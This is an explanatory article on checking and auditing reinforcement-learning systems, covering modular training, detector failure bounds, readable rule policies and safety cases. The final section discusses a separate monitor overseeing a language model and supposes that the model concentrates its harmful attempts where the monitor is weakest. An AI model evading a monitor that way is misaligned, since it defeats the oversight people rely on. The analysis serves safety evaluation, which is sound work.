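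The software first calculated the lowest subtask requirements that would meet the overall target, and trained only the four subsystems on the shortest route. One had to cross a lava room with a 97% success rate, but reached only 88% after 500,000 training steps. The software then switched to a longer route that avoided the lava. This route required five new subsystems, each with a success rate of about 99%. Once they reached it, the whole system met its target.

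The modular system trained in fewer than 2 million steps, compared with about 30 million for a single network trained on the whole maze. In a version with a rolling ball, the modular system needed 450,000 steps, while the single network still hadn't succeeded after 13 million. Neary and colleagues say the comparison isn't fair, because they told the modular system where each subtask begins and ends. The results measure how much that knowledge helps when a designer has it.

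The subsystems could also be reused. Before the agent had taken a step in one new maze, the software correctly predicted that a combination of trained subsystems would meet the target there.

The guarantee in these experiments was weaker than the theorem's because the experimenters estimated each success rate from 300 runs with randomly chosen entry states, which measures the average and not the worst case. There was also sampling error. Even if three subsystems each completed 300 runs without a failure, the 95% lower bound on the product of their average success rates would be about 0.96. The predictions still closely matched the measured success of the whole system, perhaps because the entry sets were small and contained similar states.

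Each subsystem is still a neural network, so the method replaces one black box with several smaller ones. The delivery stage could rely on a shortcut, such as following a strip of carpet to the right desk. The engineer would discover this only if the entry states included an office where the carpet leads elsewhere.

### Rare failures and independent detectors

Safety may require a failure rate far below 1%. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), who both worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, argue in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* that modular systems are much easier to check at such low failure rates. To establish by ordinary testing that a system fails less than once in a billion cases, an engineer needs on the order of a billion cases.

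Suppose instead that a car overlooks another vehicle only if three separate detectors all miss it. If each misses one vehicle in a million, and earlier misses raise the chance of the next by at most 10%, the probability that all three miss it is at most

1.1³ × (10⁻⁶)³ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸

The engineer needs only enough tests to measure each detector's own rate, which is a matter of millions of cases.

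The calculation depends on the detectors failing almost independently, which testing can hardly confirm. To measure how often the third detector fails when the other two have failed, the engineer needs cases where those two fail together, which occur about once in a trillion cases if the assumption is right. A single shared cause of failure can invalidate the calculation. If a power fault disables all three detectors once in 10 million cases, the joint failure rate is at least 10⁻⁷, about 75 billion times the calculated bound.

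Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua combine the modules with a bound of the form

P(system fails) ≤ 2 × Σⱼ P(module j fails) + P(system fails | every module works)

They assume the last term is close to zero, and give a sudden tyre explosion as an example of what it contains. For the delivery robot, the same term would contain every consequence of a missing subsystem, such as the robot blocking a fire exit even though its mapper, battery monitor and people detector all work perfectly.

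They also claim that an end-to-end system can't avoid the billion cases, which is true if the tests are drawn from ordinary use. Staged trials of rare encounters reduce the number for an end-to-end policy too. These trials divide the problem by situation instead of by module, so the tester needs a list of situations instead of a list of parts.

### Making a trained policy readable

Some researchers try to keep end-to-end training and still produce a policy that a person can inspect. Soligo and colleagues did this by penalizing long connections, which moderately reduced return. But the resulting modules divided the work by direction of movement, so an auditor who wanted to examine obstacle avoidance would not have found a module for it.

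Another approach is to train the network first and then copy its behaviour into a simpler form. VIPER, a method from 2018, produces a decision tree, which chooses an action by applying a short series of tests, such as whether a person is within two metres and whether the battery charge is below 20%. The tree controls the agent, and the original network labels each state the agent reaches with the action it would have taken. The method then retrains the tree on these labels, giving most weight to the states where a wrong action would lose the most reward.

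A verifier can check such a tree by finding which branches a region of states can reach and checking the action at the end of each. This is much easier than analysing a network with thousands of ReLU units. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, notes that VIPER produced formal verification results on several control tasks. The proofs apply to the tree, so the engineer has to install the tree in the robot and accept any performance lost in copying. The tree's questions also need inputs that mean something to a person. "Is the charge below 20%?" qualifies, but a question about the brightness of one camera pixel usually doesn't.

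Liu measured the loss for a different kind of readable policy. He trained eight networks on each of two standard tasks, CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) and Acrobot (swinging up a two-jointed arm). He divided each state variable into four ranges and recorded which action each network usually took in each combination of ranges. This gave him a set of rules for each network, and he merged the eight sets for each task into one policy. When rules conflicted, the merged policy followed the one that had matched the recorded actions most consistently.

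| Policy | CartPole (best possible 500) | Acrobot (worst possible −500) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single network | 500 | −500 |
| Average of the eight networks | 331 | −500 |
| Merged rules from actions sampled in training | 206 | −443 |
| Merged rules from the networks' preferred actions | 191 | −142 |

On CartPole, the readable rules got less than half the best network's score. On Acrobot, the rules did better than the networks, all of which failed when they always took their preferred action. The best network averaged −332 when it sampled actions from its own probabilities instead. The source of the rules mattered far more on Acrobot than on CartPole, so neither task shows how readability typically affects performance.

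Imposing the rules during training worked less well. On CartPole, it lowered the average score from 327 to 272, and all four networks that would otherwise have reached 500 got worse. The rules forced the agent's actions, and those actions then became evidence for the rules, so the agent couldn't discover that a rule was bad by trying something else.

### What an audit establishes

An audit lets an outsider check a stated claim against evidence, so its value depends on the claim. Liu distinguishes several claims that "auditable" could refer to, and in some of his experiments a system passes one check and fails another.

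One check is whether the log of a policy's actions is genuine. Liu linked the records with cryptographic hashes, short codes that change if anyone edits the data, and replayed the recorded actions in the simulator. When he altered one reward in a copy of the log, the checking software rejected the copy at the first step. But a genuine log shows only what the policy did, not why, and it can't prove that whoever set up the recording was honest.

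Another check is how often the policy uses its readable rules. In an early version, Liu admitted only rules that matched at least 90% of the recorded actions. So few rules qualified that the merged policy passed every decision in the test to one of the original networks. An auditor who read the rules without checking how often the policy used them would have missed that they had no effect on its behaviour. With the threshold at 70%, the policy used rules for 98.3% of its decisions on CartPole.

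The most striking result concerns whether similar rules mean similar behaviour. Liu measured the overlap between two rule sets A and B as

(rules in both A and B) / (rules in A or B or both)

On CartPole, the overlap averaged 0.56 over all 28 pairs of networks. He then compared one pair, whose overlap was 0.58, on 10,000 fresh states. The pair's two rule sets prescribed the same action in all 77 conditions they shared, yet the networks chose the same action in only 51.4% of the states. Always guessing a network's more frequent action would have been right 51.3% of the time.

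Part of the explanation is that each network behaved oddly in states the other had reached. One chose the same action in 4,994 of 5,000 such states, and the other did so in all 5,000. Each variable is also divided into only four broad ranges, so two networks can usually agree within a range and still differ in most of the states that come up.

This single-author preprint covers two small tasks, and its agreement figure comes from one pair of networks. One of those networks scored 500 in Liu's tests and the other about 131, so it isn't surprising that they behaved differently. Balancing a pole also involves constant small corrections to the left and right, so two good controllers could often disagree without either being wrong. The result still refutes the general claim that matching descriptions imply matching behaviour. A manufacturer's new robot therefore needs its own trials even if its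 extracted rules are nearly the same as those of a robot that passed.

### Safety cases for large models

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. Engineers have long written safety cases for railways and nuclear plants. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed them for large models trained partly by reinforcement learning.

A safety case doesn't require a modular system. For the delivery robot, the main claim might be that it injures someone in fewer than one in a million episodes. Support for that claim would include a list of dangerous situations, estimates of how often each occurs and how often the robot fails in it, and an argument that the list is nearly complete. Records of ordinary episodes could show how often each situation occurs, and staged trials of an end-to-end policy or of separate subsystems could show how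 often the robot fails in it. A reviewer can dispute the list without repeating the trials.

The list is much harder to make for a language model that writes code and uses other software, because its inputs can be any text and its tasks are open-ended. EASA's coverage requirements, by comparison, start from a declared range of operating conditions. A developer might instead argue that the model lacks the ability to cause serious harm, or that a separate monitor would stop it.

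The second argument is a form of decomposition and depends on the same assumption as the three vehicle detectors. If the model attempts something harmful in one task in 10,000 and the monitor misses 1% of harmful actions in tests, multiplying the rates gives one undetected attempt per million tasks. But the model may make its attempts in the cases where the monitor is weakest. In the worst case, the monitor misses all of them, which gives one undetected attempt per 10,000 tasks.

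To show that the monitor misses at most 1% of this model's own attempts, the developer would need it to catch about 300 of them without a miss. That would require around 3 million ordinary tasks and some other reliable way to recognise an attempt. Altering the model to misbehave more often would produce the 300 attempts sooner, but the altered model's attempts might be easier to catch.
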